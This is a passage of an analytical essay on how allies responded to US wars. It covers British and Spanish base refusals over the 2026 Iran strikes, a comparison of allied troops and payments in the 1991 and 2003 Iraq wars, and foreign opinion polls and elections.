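Britain said less about its reasons, which seem to have been more strictly legal. Under a long-standing agreement, the United States must ask before launching operations from British bases, and Britain refused its request to use them against Iran. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* cites British press reports that the refusal followed advice from the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, who was concerned that Britain would be complicit in an unlawful act. Under the General Assembly's Definition of Aggression, a state that lets another use its territory to commit aggression is itself an aggressor. Lawyers disagree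 about how broadly this applies. According to Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026), merely lending a base would not necessarily count as aggression, though Britain would still have risked a share of the responsibility.

Britain partly changed its answer on 1 March, the second day of the war. Iran had been striking airports, hotels and bases in Gulf states that had not attacked it, and they asked Britain for help. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced in *PM statement on Iran* (2026) that the United States could use British bases for the "specific and limited defensive purpose" of destroying Iranian missiles in their depots or on their launchers. He cited the collective self-defence of allies and the protection of British lives, and the government published a summary of its legal advice. "We all remember the mistakes of Iraq," he added.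 The permission covered RAF Fairford in England and Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean.

The summary limited American aircraft to missile facilities that had been used to strike regional allies, and to the defence of countries "not previously involved in the conflict". Under these terms, a bomber from Fairford could destroy a launcher that had fired at Dubai but not one that threatened only Israel or American troops. Chatham House doubted that pilots would accept such a rule while their own side was under fire. Just Security added that the American military runs offensive and defensive missions through the same bases and commands, and that Britain might have no way to check which was which. If they are right, the restriction protected Iran and constrained the Americans much less than its wording suggests.

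The timing is consistent with the government following legal advice, because Iran's attacks on third countries created a right of self-defence that had not existed on 28 February. But those attacks also endangered some 200,000 British citizens in the region, and Chatham House thought the formula was partly meant to placate President Trump, who was furious about the first refusal. Starmer's ministers avoided saying whether the American attack was lawful, so the refusal is better evidence of their opinion than their statements. Just Security inferred from it that they thought the attack was unlawful.

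Governments in the Gulf had reasons to be even less candid. Those that host American forces insisted that they had not allowed attacks on Iran from their bases, and Iran had declared all such bases legitimate targets. Yet on 2 March friendly fire over Kuwait brought down three American F-15E fighters that were supporting the campaign. Just Security points out that Kuwait must at least have opened its airspace to them.

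France was publicly defending the international legal order by early March, according to Chatham House, and had forces in the Mediterranean alongside Greek ones. Spain sent its most advanced warship to join them. Like Britain, its government thus distinguished between helping to protect the region and helping to attack Iran.

### What the refusals changed for the campaign

The United States moved 15 aircraft, including refuelling tankers, out of Rota and Morón within days, according to MercoPress' *Trump threatens to cut off all trade with Spain after base refusal* (2026). It also lost Morón as a starting point for long-range bomber missions. After Spain closed its airspace, American planes bound for the Middle East had to fly around the country, which used more fuel and made missions longer.

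None of this stopped the campaign. By 3 March the Israeli ambassador to the United Nations was claiming control of almost all of Iran's airspace. Trump said that the United States did not need the Spanish bases and could use them anyway. He had an obvious motive to play down the loss, but the comparison with Turkey supports his claim that the bases were not needed. In 2003 the planners had no other way to bring an armoured division into northern Iraq, so the Turkish parliament's refusal could remove a front from the war. Tankers that leave Spain can fly from other airfields at some extra expense. The loss would have been more serious if Britain and the other European hosts had all held to a complete refusal at the same time.

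### Washington's retaliation

On 3 March Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Spain. MercoPress reported that trade lawyers doubted he could. The obvious statute to use, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, requires an "unusual and extraordinary" threat, and it would be hard to argue that Spain poses one. European Union members also negotiate trade as a single bloc.

Trump repeated the order on 8 July at a NATO summit in Ankara, telling his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to stop all trade with Spain immediately. Trade had "continued normally" after the March threat, according to *Trump orders halt to US trade with Spain over NATO spending, Iran* (Pamuk and Latona, 2026). This time Trump complained as much about Spain's refusal to spend 5 per cent of its national income on defence as about Iran. Madrid described relations as "calm" and "positive", according to *Spain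 plays down Trump’s trade embargo threat, saying there is ‘no tension’* (Xu, 2026).

Informal pressure is harder to measure. El Español's *La discreta estrategia de Trump para aislar a la economía española* (August 2026) found no formal embargo but described an effort to isolate Spain economically. It reported that Washington had left Spain out of a technology alliance with other European states and had suggested that American companies limit their investment there. It also reported that American companies had withdrawn almost €7.8 billion since Trump returned to office. That period began more than a year before the Iran war, however, and the article's list of American grievances included defence spending, Gaza and Spain's ties to China and Huawei. The base refusal could therefore account for only a small part of the pressure.

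The most concrete penalty is also hard to attribute to the Iran war. In October 2026 the US Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping, proposed a fee of $200,000 for each voyage by a Spanish-flagged ship, as 24 Chasa's *Морската комисия на САЩ иска 200 000 долара за всеки курс* reported. The commission had opened its inquiry in December 2024, after Spain reportedly turned away three ships because they carried cargo to or from Israel. The war may have made the commission readier to act, but its case against Spain was already open.

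### Building at Morón

In June 2026, while Trump was threatening Spain, the US Air Force approved a contract worth up to $400 million over ten years for building and maintenance at Morón. The two governments had renewed their agreement on the joint use of the bases days earlier. El Español's *Estados Unidos invertirá 400 millones de dólares en la Base Aérea* (2026) reports that the Air Force committed only $35,000 at the start.

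A second project is more striking because it concerns the missions that Spain had refused. *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026) reported in August that the Air Force would enlarge the parking area for heavy bombers. The enlarged area will hold nine more unarmed B-52s or three armed ones, according to Fakti.bg's *The US will spend up to $ 100 million*. The present area cannot take armed bombers because the safety distances around their weapons would reach nearby buildings. The work will cost between $25 million and $100 million and should take 1,038 days.

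Some of this reflects earlier plans, since the Americans had announced 15 new munitions stores at Morón in November 2025, before the war. But the bomber project is in the Air Force's budget for 2027, and officials could have dropped it if they had thought Spain would no longer host American forces. They seem to expect Spain to answer a later request differently. If construction begins in the autumn of 2026, it will finish in the middle of 2029, after Trump's term has ended and after Spain's next general election. The base will then have parking for armed bombers, but the United States will still need Spain's permission to fly them from there to a war.

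## Allies, troops and money: the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 Iraq war compared

Because some states refused bases and airspace, American aircraft had to fly somewhat longer, and in 2003 the United States lost a front in northern Iraq. Missing soldiers and money are easier to count, and they can be compared across the two American wars against Saddam Hussein's Iraq. In 1991 a coalition drove his army out of Kuwait with the Security Council's authorization, and other governments paid most of the American bill. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without authorization and paid nearly the whole bill itself, along with some of its partners' expenses. The wars differed in many other ways, so the lack of authorization can explain only part of the difference in support.

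### Who paid for the 1991 war

Iraq occupied Kuwait on 2 August 1990. American officials asked other governments for money that August and September, and six of them pledged $9.7 billion. The Security Council authorized force in late November. A second appeal, early in 1991, brought pledges of another $44.8 billion from the same six. By April 1992 foreign governments had paid $53.7 billion, almost everything they had promised, according to *Operations Desert Shield/Storm* (1992). That report is an audit by the General Accounting Office, which checks federal spending for Congress.

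| Donor | Cash | In kind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $12.8 billion | $4.0 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Kuwait | $16.0 billion | $0.04 billion | $16.1 billion |
| Japan | $9.4 billion | $0.6 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Germany | $5.8 billion | $0.7 billion | $6.5 billion |
| United Arab Emirates | $3.9 billion | $0.2 billion | $4.1 billion |
| South Korea | $0.15 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.25 billion |

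The Saudi government supplied fuel, food, water, transport and buildings. Germany sent 60 vehicles for detecting chemical weapons, along with old East German army trucks, some of which arrived in poor condition. American officers had to guess what much of this was worth. They did not know what the Saudis had paid for fuel, for example, so they valued it at $1.08 a gallon, the Pentagon's average price for jet fuel in September 1990.

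The Defense Department put the cost of the war at $61.1 billion, so the allies covered about 88 per cent of it. The United States never replaced some of the equipment it used up, which reduced its bill further. *Lindsey is in the Ball Park* (2002), by the Democratic staff of the House Budget Committee, puts the net charge to the federal budget at $2.1 billion. *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010), by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), cites a Pentagon estimate from January 1993 that put the net cost at $4.7 billion.

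Experts disagreed widely at the time about the cost of the 1991 Gulf War. Some estimates were so low that the United States stood to profit from the $53 billion its allies had pledged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Putting a Price Tag on War Proves to Be a Battle*.

GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991) records that 24 states and the European Commission also pledged $16.2 billion to countries hurt by the crisis and had delivered $10.6 billion by October 1991.

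In the 1991 Gulf War, thirty countries sent units to fight alongside about 500,000 Americans, who made up roughly three-quarters of the force by the usual estimates. Britain, Egypt, France and Syria sent sizeable ground forces.

### The quarrel with France and Germany

Chancellor Schröder kept to his campaign position on Iraq after narrowly winning the 2002 election. On 21 January 2003 he told a party rally that Germany would not vote for a resolution that legitimized war. France's foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, had hinted at a veto the day before. On 22 January President Chirac and Schröder announced a common position, and Donald Rumsfeld, the American defense secretary, dismissed their countries as "old Europe".

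Many other European governments sided with Washington. On 30 January several newspapers published a letter of support from the leaders of Britain, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Hungary, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain. Ten more states in central and eastern Europe issued a statement on 5 February offering to join a coalition to disarm Iraq. NATO had recently invited seven of the ten to join, and the US Senate had not yet ratified their membership. Chirac told the governments waiting to join the European Union that they had missed a good opportunity to keep quiet.

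The dispute then reached NATO. Washington wanted the alliance to plan the defence of Turkey against an Iraqi counterattack, with radar aircraft, anti-missile batteries and units trained to deal with chemical weapons. On 10 February France, Germany and Belgium blocked the planning, arguing that going ahead would treat war as inevitable while UN inspectors were still working in Iraq. Turkey responded by requesting consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty. Six days later the other allies bypassed France by moving the decision to a committee on which it did not sit, and Germany and Belgium gave way.

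On 5 March France, Russia and Germany declared that they would not let a resolution authorizing force pass. Five days later Chirac said on television that France would vote no whatever the circumstances. His words allowed the British government to blame France when it abandoned the draft resolution a week later.

German policy was less hostile in practice. Germany supplied missiles for the batteries that the Dutch army sent to Turkey, and German soldiers guarded American bases in Germany. But neither Germany nor France would pay for the war or send troops to Iraq.

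The Council provided part of the missing authorization after the invasion. Resolution 1511, adopted unanimously on 16 October 2003, authorized a multinational force in Iraq under unified command. France, Germany and Russia voted for it but immediately announced that they would send no soldiers or additional money. In December the Pentagon barred companies from countries that had opposed the war from bidding for $18.6 billion of reconstruction contracts. Within days James Baker, President Bush's envoy, visited Paris and Berlin to ask for relief on Iraq's debts, and both governments agreed in principle.

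### Soldiers, subsidies and pledges for Iraq

In March 2003 the White House named 48 partners in its "coalition of the willing". The list included Micronesia, Palau and the Marshall Islands, which had no armies, and Turkey, whose parliament had just refused to let American troops in. Joseph Christoff, a GAO director, told a House subcommittee in *Stabilizing and Rebuilding Iraq* (2007) that 33 countries besides the United States had 24,000 soldiers in Iraq in December 2003. By May 2007 there were 12,600 from 25 countries, alongside 145,000 Americans.

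Britain sent by far the most troops of any US ally. It had 46,000 at the time of the invasion and 7,100 by November 2006. Poland commanded a division south of Baghdad and had 2,500 soldiers of its own there at the peak, and South Korea sent up to 3,600. Egypt, France and Syria, which had all fought in 1991, sent no troops.

Eight countries withdrew their troops from Iraq during 2004. Spain's new government pulled out its 1,300 soldiers much sooner than Washington had expected, after violence grew in their area, and Honduras and the Dominican Republic soon followed. American officials and the departing governments attributed the withdrawals to completed missions, domestic politics and worsening security, all of which concern what happened after the invasion. Lack of authorization is unlikely to have been the reason, since these governments knew the war was unauthorized when they joined it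 a year earlier.

The United States also paid to keep some of its partners there. It spent about $1.5 billion on transporting, feeding and equipping other countries' forces between 2003 and early 2007. Two-thirds of this went to Poland and the countries whose troops it commanded, and a fifth went to Jordan, mainly for guarding its border. The Pentagon generally limited the subsidies to countries that could not easily afford to take part. A rare exception was $5.6 million for Britain, which had improved its air base on Cyprus to meet American needs.

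At a donors' conference in Madrid a week after the Council adopted Resolution 1511, donors other than the United States pledged $13.6 billion to rebuild Iraq. Japan promised $4.9 billion, mostly in loans, and the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) planned to lend at least $5.6 billion. The other donors together pledged only about $3.1 billion. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which had each paid more than $16 billion in 1991, offered $500 million each. Germany pledged nothing of its own, although it helped to fund the European Commission, which pledged $236 million. France does not appear among the donors.

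By April 2007 the pledges had grown to $15.6 billion, partly because Iran offered a $1 billion loan. Iraq had by then received about $3 billion in grants and drawn $436 million in loans, together 22 per cent of the amount pledged. Iraq caused part of the delay because it had no working system for approving projects financed by foreign loans, which held up the World Bank and Japan.

| | 1991 | 2003 and after |
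|---|---|---|
| Security Council authorization | For the war | For the force in Iraq from October 2003, not for the invasion |
| American military cost | $61 billion | $54 billion to September 2003, $715 billion to 2010 |
| Allied payments to the American military | $53.7 billion | No comparable fund |
| Other countries with troops | 30 | 33 in December 2003, 25 in May 2007 |
| Their share of all foreign troops | About a quarter | 8 per cent in May 2007 |
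| Civil aid from others | $16.2 billion pledged, $10.6 billion delivered by October 1991 | $15.6 billion pledged, $3.4 billion delivered by April 2007 |

Pledges of civil aid were about the same size in both wars. Almost all the difference was in payments to the American military, which came to tens of billions of dollars in 1991 and practically nothing in 2003.

### How much the missing mandate explains

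There is some direct evidence that a Security Council mandate made states more willing to help. In September 2002 the House Budget Committee's Democratic staff wrote that Saudi Arabia's permission to use its territory and airspace was apparently linked to whether the Council authorized force. French officers reportedly visited the Pentagon that December to discuss what France might contribute if the Council approved a war. Japan's behaviour in 1991 also suggests that a mandate helped. American officials thought Japan had promised them $9 billion, but Tokyo had meant the money for the whole multinational force and gave some of it to other members. Japan may have found a coalition with the Council's approval easier to support than a purely American war.

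But a mandate cannot explain why some governments paid so much more than others in 1991, since they all had the same one. *Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War* considers four possible influences on a state's contribution: its size, the threat it perceives, its dependence on its allies, and its domestic politics.

Most of the money for the 1991 war fits the explanation that states paid because Iraq threatened them. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates paid 69 per cent of the total. Iraq had conquered Kuwait and had an army on the Saudi border, so these governments were paying for their own rescue or protection. In 2003 Iraq occupied no other country's territory, and a war to overthrow its government offered them much less, which a Security Council resolution would not have changed.

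Dependence on American protection helps to explain why Japan and Germany contributed in 1991. Domestic opposition made it hard for either to send soldiers, so they sent money instead. By 2003 the Soviet Union had been gone for over a decade, and Germany depended less on American protection and could refuse. Japan still needed American help against North Korea. It pledged more for Iraq than any other country and also sent troops, which it had not done during the 1991 war. The alignment account would predict these changes.

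Resolution 1511 is the closest thing to a test of the effect of authorization on its own. If the lack of a mandate had been the main reason governments withheld troops, they should have sent more once the Council supplied one. Instead the number of partner troops fell by almost half over the next three and a half years. The test is imperfect, because a mandate in October 2003 carried less weight than one in March would have. The resolution did not declare the invasion lawful, several governments had already promised their voters to stay out, and a bomb had destroyed the UN's headquarters in Baghdad in August. But France and Germany voted for the resolution and still refused to help carry it out, so their refusal no longer depended on the Council.

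The American government's preferences also affected the gap. Partners who bring troops and money usually want a say in how the war is fought, and the Bush administration did not want to share command. In *When Does the Mission Determine the Coalition*, the political scientist Kreps studied the war in Afghanistan, where the United States did most of the early fighting alone and brought in many partners later. She argues that a state accepts the burden of working with partners when it expects a long commitment and their help is useful in the field. Washington had wide international support over Afghanistan, so a lack of legitimacy cannot explain why it fought mostly alone at first. On her reasoning, the United States needed partners less for the three weeks of fighting in Iraq than for the occupation, which it did not expect to last for years. It asked for the most help after Iraq had become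 dangerous, when other governments had the least reason to go.

The United States also paid partners when it had the Security Council's support, cancelling about $7 billion of Egypt's military debt during the Gulf crisis of 1990. *Buying Allies* (Henke 2019) examines the money and favours that states receive for joining military coalitions, and distinguishes subsidies for a deployment from political side-deals on unrelated matters. It lists countries that lack the means to deploy among those most likely to be paid. The American spending on the Polish-led division fits this description well.

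Henke's *Article Review 112 on Divided Priorities* (2019) argues that allies with their own interest in an intervention join on their own terms, while others must be coerced, bought or bargained into it. A mandate might make such bargaining cheaper, but Washington spent only $1.5 billion on subsidies, less than half a per cent of what the Iraq war had cost it by 2006. The subsidies were therefore a small consequence of invading without authorization, even if it caused all of them.

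### If the 1991 share had held

In 1991 other governments paid 88 per cent of the Gulf War's cost to the United States. CRS puts the military cost of the Iraq war from 2003 to 2010 at $715 billion. If other governments had paid the same share, they would have contributed about $629 billion.

This figure is far too high as an estimate of what the missing mandate cost. The donors' pledges covered the eight months from August 1990 to March 1991, and no group of allies has ever paid for most of an American occupation lasting years. CRS also warns that its Iraq figure seems to cover a broader range of expenses than the Pentagon's figure for 1991.

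A fairer comparison uses only the preparations for the 2003 war and its first months. House Budget Committee Democrats (2006) put the cost at $2.5 billion before the invasion and $51 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2003. If allies had covered 88 per cent of that $53.5 billion, as they did for the Gulf War, they would have paid $47 billion.

Even that assumes the Gulf states would have paid as if Iraq had invaded one of them. Without their money, the allied share in 1991 would have been 27 per cent, and the same share for 2003 would be about $15 billion. If Schröder would have refused to support the war even with a resolution, as he said, subtracting Germany's share as well leaves about $9 billion, nearly all of it from Japan.

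The figure of $9 billion may be somewhat low, because the Gulf states might have paid something for an authorized war, given the Saudi interest in a resolution. But the likely loss is much closer to $9 billion than to $47 billion.

These sums leave out soldiers, who might have been the more valuable contribution once the occupation began. In 2006 the war cost the United States about $100 billion, or roughly $700,000 for each American soldier in Iraq. At that rate, replacing the 11,400 partner troops who had left by May 2007 would have cost about $8 billion a year. This estimate is crude because an additional soldier costs less than the average one and Washington did not replace every soldier who left. The troops also left an occupation that the Council had authorized, so the $8 billion is a consequence of a long and violent war.

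## Polls and elections: opinion of the United States and the fate of leaders who joined the Iraq war

Several governments that joined the Iraq war did so against the wishes of most of their voters. Pew Research Center's *America's Image Further Erodes, Europeans Want Weaker Ties* (2003) found that in the week before the invasion, 81 per cent of Spaniards and Italians, 73 per cent of Poles and 51 per cent of Britons opposed taking part. Unpopularity abroad harms the attacker when somebody acts on it, for example when a parliament refuses a request or voters replace a helpful ally with a less helpful one. Polls measure this unpopularity in great detail, but its effects are much harder to establish.

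### Opinion of the United States, 2002 to 2009

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, has asked people in dozens of countries since 2002 whether they have a favourable opinion of the United States. The table gives the percentage who said they did. The figures for Jordan and Indonesia come from Pew's *Confidence in Obama Lifts U.S. Image Around the World* (2009) and the others from its *Topline questionnaire* (2026). A dash means that neither document has a figure for that survey.

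| | Summer 2002 | March 2003 | May 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 75 | 49 | 70 | 58 | 55 | 56 | 51 | 53 | 69 |
| France | 63 | 31 | 43 | 37 | 43 | 39 | 39 | 42 | 74 |
| Germany | 61 | 25 | 45 | 38 | 41 | 37 | 30 | 31 | 64 |
| Spain | – | 13 | 38 | – | 41 | 22 | 34 | 33 | 58 |
| Turkey | 30 | 12 | 15 | 29 | 23 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
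| Jordan | 25 | – | 1 | – | 21 | 15 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Indonesia | 61 | – | 15 | – | 38 | 30 | 29 | 37 | 63 |

The March 2003 polls sampled about 500 people in most countries, with a margin of error of five points either way, so changes of a few points from one year to the next mean little.

American popularity was already falling before the quarrel over Iraq. In surveys by the US State Department in 1999 and 2000, 83 per cent of Britons, 78 per cent of Germans, 75 per cent of Indonesians and 52 per cent of Turks had a favourable opinion of the United States. Elizabeth Mueller Gross, who helped to run Pew's surveys, told RFE/RL (2003) that the decline between then and 2002 had been "precipitous". The French were an exception, at 62 per cent in the earlier surveys and 63 per cent in 2002.

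Western Europe's largest drop in opinion of the United States came between the summer of 2002 and mid-March 2003, when favourable ratings fell 26 points in Britain, 32 in France and 36 in Germany. Interviewing ended on 17 March, the day Washington gave up on a new Security Council resolution, so respondents were not reacting to the war itself. In these three countries the drop came before the invasion, although Andrew Kohut, Pew's president, later summed up the decade for a committee by saying that favourable ratings had plunged after it (Kohut 2010).

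The timing fits the illegality account, which predicts that a state loses standing abroad when the Council withholds permission. Expectations about the war also count against a simple outcomes account. In France 73 per cent of respondents, and in Germany 71 per cent, thought Iraqis would be better off once Saddam Hussein had gone, but most of them opposed the war. They may have feared other results, as more than a third of the French expected a less stable Middle East.

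But in the same survey, 76 per cent of the French and 68 per cent of the Germans who thought American policy was harming their country blamed mostly George W. Bush rather than America in general. Turks and Russians were more inclined to blame America. A poll cannot easily separate objections to an unauthorized war from dislike of the president who wanted it, particularly when both had been growing for months.

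### Victory, missing weapons and Abu Ghraib

Baghdad fell in April, and by May favourable opinion of the United States had recovered by 12 points in France, 20 in Germany, 21 in Britain and 25 in Spain. The survey report, quoted in Dawn's *Opinion of US dipping*, attributed the improvement to the speed of the war and a widespread belief that Iraqis were better off. The invasion was still unlawful in May, so the recovery supports the outcomes account. There was no such recovery in the Muslim countries, where favourable opinion was down to 15 per cent in Indonesia and 1 per cent in Jordan. Neither country was surveyed in March, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall came before the invasion.

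The European recovery did not last. In January 2004 David Kay, who had led the American search for Iraq's weapons, told the Senate that he did not believe the stockpiles had existed. *The Pew Global Attitudes Project*, from the Council of American Ambassadors, reports that favourable opinion fell by 12 points in Britain, 7 in Germany and 6 in France between May 2003 and February 2004. PBS (2004) noted that the British fall was the sharpest. The missing weapons may explain this, because Tony Blair's government had based its case for war on them, while most French and German voters had never accepted that case. But the insurgency was growing in the same months and would have had a similar effect.

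The photographs of American guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad, appeared at the end of April 2004, so they can't explain the results of the February survey. By the next survey, in spring 2005, favourable opinion of the United States had fallen by 3 points in Britain and by 6 in Turkey, and had risen by 3 in Germany and by 6 in France. One of the worst scandals of the war thus had little visible effect on this question a year later, at least in Europe, though it may have prevented a recovery.

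German opinion of the United States was 36 points lower on the eve of war than in the summer of 2002. It was 16 points below the 2002 level after the fall of Baghdad, 23 below in early 2004 and 31 below in 2007. In Britain, the losses at the same dates were 26, 5, 17 and 24 points. In both countries, the quick success reversed much of the loss, but the long occupation brought most of it back. In France, the loss hardly changed after 2003, staying between 20 and 26 points until 2008.

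Two other shifts in opinion have little to do with the legality of the invasion. The share of Indonesians with a favourable view of the United States more than doubled between 2003 and 2005, which observers usually attribute to American relief after the tsunami of December 2004. In Turkey the share was back at its 2002 level by early 2004, then fell to 9 per cent in 2007, four years after the invasion. Turks had other grievances in those years, above all over the Kurds in northern Iraq.

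Between 2008 and 2009, favourable opinion of the United States rose by 33 points in Germany, 32 in France, 25 in Spain and 16 in Britain, reversing almost all of the earlier loss in Western Europe. American troops were still in Iraq and no court or Council had revised its view of the invasion, but Barack Obama had replaced George W. Bush as president. In 2008, 14 per cent of Germans trusted Bush to do the right thing in world affairs, and in 2009, 93 per cent trusted Obama. Pew Research Center found that views of the United States were more closely linked to confidence in Obama himself than to opinions of the specific policies it had asked about.

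Opinion of the United States barely recovered in Jordan and Turkey. Even in Western Europe, most people outside Germany still thought American foreign policy ignored their country's interests, including 66 per cent of the French and 78 per cent of Spaniards. Still, a loss of goodwill that an election can mostly reverse does less damage than one that lasts for a generation.

### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

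Opinion of the United States has also fallen sharply without a war. In the summer of 2020, during Donald Trump's first term and the pandemic, 26 per cent of Germans, 31 per cent of the French and 41 per cent of Britons had a favourable opinion of the country. The German and French figures were about the same as in March 2003, and the British figure was lower. Any estimate of how the strikes on Iran affected opinion of the United States has to allow for declines with other causes.

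| Favourable opinion of the United States, per cent | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 54 | 50 | 41 |
| France | 46 | 36 | 27 |
| Germany | 49 | 33 | 27 |
| Spain | 48 | 31 | 30 |
| Turkey | 18 | 25 | 13 |
| Indonesia | 57 | 48 | 29 |

Pew held its 2025 interviews between January and April, KERO reported, before American forces first bombed Iran that June. Favourable opinion of the United States had by then fallen in 15 of 24 countries. Dawn singled out Mexico, Poland and Canada, which Trump had said should become the 51st American state. In Germany and Spain, most of the decline since 2024 had happened by the time of these interviews, so the war can have caused little of it. In Britain, Turkey and Indonesia, most or all of the decline came after them.

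The 2026 survey covered 42,151 adults in 36 countries, not including Jordan, between 8 February and 13 May. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports that a median of 37 per cent had a favourable opinion of the United States and 57 per cent an unfavourable one. Opinion had worsened in 15 of the 24 countries with figures for both years and improved only in Mexico.

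The war began three weeks into the fieldwork. Pew Research Center's *What happens when war breaks out in the middle of a survey* (2026) describes a regression comparing people interviewed earlier and later, controlling for age, sex, education and, where possible, political ideology. People interviewed later had a worse opinion of the United States in eight countries: Greece, India, Italy, Kenya, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Sweden and Thailand. In Germany and Spain, where opinion was already very low, there was no significant change.

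This is better evidence than a comparison of two years. But in many countries all the interviews took place after the first strikes, so the method could detect only a continuing decline, not the initial shock. These countries included nearly all the Muslim publics, because interviewers waited until after Ramadan. The results also do not show what people objected to. In South Korea, which depends on energy shipped through the Strait of Hormuz, opinion of the United States fell together with confidence in the national economy. A South Korean who resents expensive petrol is reacting to an effect of the war, and might have reacted the same way if the war had been lawful.

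Favourable opinion of the United States among Nigerian Muslims fell from 73 per cent to 36 in a year, while about eight in ten Nigerian Christians remained favourable. Tariffs would not divide Nigerians by religion, but an attack on a Muslim country might. Washington's support for Israel in Gaza and its other dealings with Muslims could also have contributed.

Elsewhere there are strong explanations other than the Iran war. Across the 36 countries, a median of 74 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of Iran, 76 per cent of his handling of Gaza and 77 per cent of his tariffs. In the ten European countries, disapproval was highest over tariffs and over Greenland, the Danish territory that Trump wanted to control, at 85 per cent each, compared with 78 per cent for Iran. According to KIRO 7's *China and Xi are seen more favorably than the US and Trump*, Laura Silver, one of the researchers,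 told the Associated Press that the war had affected views of Trump and of America's contribution to peace, but she also named Greenland, Venezuela and Gaza. In 25 of the 36 countries, more people now had a favourable view of China than of the United States.

Opinion of the United States is now tied more closely to opinion of its president than in earlier years. In all 36 countries, people with confidence in Trump had a better opinion of the United States than people without it. Schulman (2026), in *International views of the U.S. and its president are increasingly correlated*, found that this link was much weaker under Joe Biden and in Trump's first term. If opinion of the country now follows opinion of the president this closely, a successor could improve it quickly, as Obama did in 2009. The Iran war's separate contribution to the decline would also be smaller than the raw figures suggest.

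### Did governments act on it?

*In Search of Soft Power* (Goldsmith and Horiuchi 2012) examines whether foreign opinion of the United States affected other countries' foreign policy in the year of the Iraq invasion. It tests the political scientist Joseph Nye's idea that a country can get what it wants by attracting others as well as by paying or threatening them. Goldsmith and Horiuchi thought that leaders worry less about whether voters like American films or values than about what voters think of current American policy.

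Their data came from three surveys by Gallup International between June 2002 and May 2003, which together covered 58 countries outside the United States. Respondents said whether American foreign policy had a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on their own country. Goldsmith and Horiuchi subtracted the negative share from the positive one and used the result to predict three decisions:

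- whether the country sent troops to Iraq by the end of 2003;
- whether it brought into force that year an agreement not to hand Americans over to the International Criminal Court, which Washington was demanding with threats to cut military aid;
- how often it voted with the United States on the 15 General Assembly resolutions that the State Department had marked as important.

They expected opinion to matter most on issues voters were following. Newspapers outside the United States published about ten times as many articles on the Iraq war as on the court, and usually more than twenty times as many as on the Assembly. As they expected, opinion had a large effect on decisions to send troops, even after they controlled for various kinds of hard power, and small but statistically significant effects on the other two decisions.

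They also compared similar countries. In the summer of 2002, 14 per cent of Turks and 15 per cent of Bulgarians thought American policy was good for them, but 66 per cent of Turks thought it harmful, compared with 28 per cent of Bulgarians. Both governments wanted to support the war. Turkey's parliament refused, while Bulgaria's approved participation by 165 votes to none, with 48 abstentions. The comparison of Britain, Australia and Canada is less persuasive. Canada stayed out and had the most negative balance of opinion, but 51 per cent of Australians thought American policy harmful, compared with 53 per cent of Canadians.

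The main result also calls for caution because it covers a single year, so it cannot show that a government changed its policy when its public changed its mind. A leader who means to send troops will usually campaign for the deployment beforehand, which may improve public opinion of American policy. Goldsmith and Horiuchi acknowledge this problem. They also wrote that all the decisions came after the surveys, but the last survey began on 14 April 2003, when British and Australian troops had already been fighting for weeks. As a check, they repeated the analysis with only the two earlier surveys.

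In March 2003 only 13 per cent of people in Spain and 12 per cent in Turkey had a favourable opinion of the United States, but the Spanish government still joined the coalition and sent troops later that year. José María Aznar, the prime minister, had an absolute majority and a disciplined party. Turkey's leaders also had a majority but allowed a free vote. Public opinion probably decided the matter in Turkey because members of parliament could vote freely, while Spanish voters had to wait for an election. Turkish voters were more divided after the decision than before it. Pew found that 52 per cent thought parliament had been right to refuse the Americans and 37 per cent thought it had been wrong, although the great majority had opposed lending the bases a few months earlier.

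The political scientists Robert Keohane and Peter Katzenstein, however, found that anti-American opinion had no effect on a range of diplomatic issues, including membership of the coalition of the willing. Goldsmith and Horiuchi answer that the White House's list of members was a poor measure, since it mixed countries that sent soldiers with countries that offered little or, like Turkey, had hardly agreed to be on it. Their objection seems right, and it also means that the effect of opinion appears mainly where the United States asked for a lot and newspapers covered the request heavily.

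Monti Datta's earlier study (2009) also found that countries whose publics thought worse of the United States gave less support to American positions in the General Assembly. Goldsmith and Horiuchi cite him as one of the few researchers to study the question systematically. Such studies are limited because Assembly votes are largely symbolic, and because a country with a long history of opposing Washington is likely to have both a hostile public and a hostile voting record, whatever happened in Iraq. Goldsmith and Horiuchi found only a small effect on the same kind of vote, which suggests that little was at stake in these votes.

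There is no comparable research on the Iran war yet. Ipsos' *The Iran Conflict* (2026) found that, on average across 31 countries, 81 per cent of people wanted their own country to stay out of it. Nearly all those governments did stay out, but many would have done so even if the public had been more supportive.

### Leaders who joined, and one who refused

Voters could punish leaders over Iraq at elections, but they were also voting on other issues, such as taxes and hospitals, and each country held only one or two elections while the war was still an issue. A single result can therefore be used to disprove a general claim, such as that leaders who joined the war always lost office, more easily than to measure how much the war affected the vote.

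Before Spain's election in March 2004, Aznar was retiring and his Popular Party led the polls under Mariano Rajoy, even though the war was unpopular. On 11 March, three days before the vote, Islamist bombers killed more than 190 people on commuter trains in Madrid. The government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA and kept doing so as evidence pointed elsewhere. The Socialists won and withdrew Spain's troops from Iraq within weeks.

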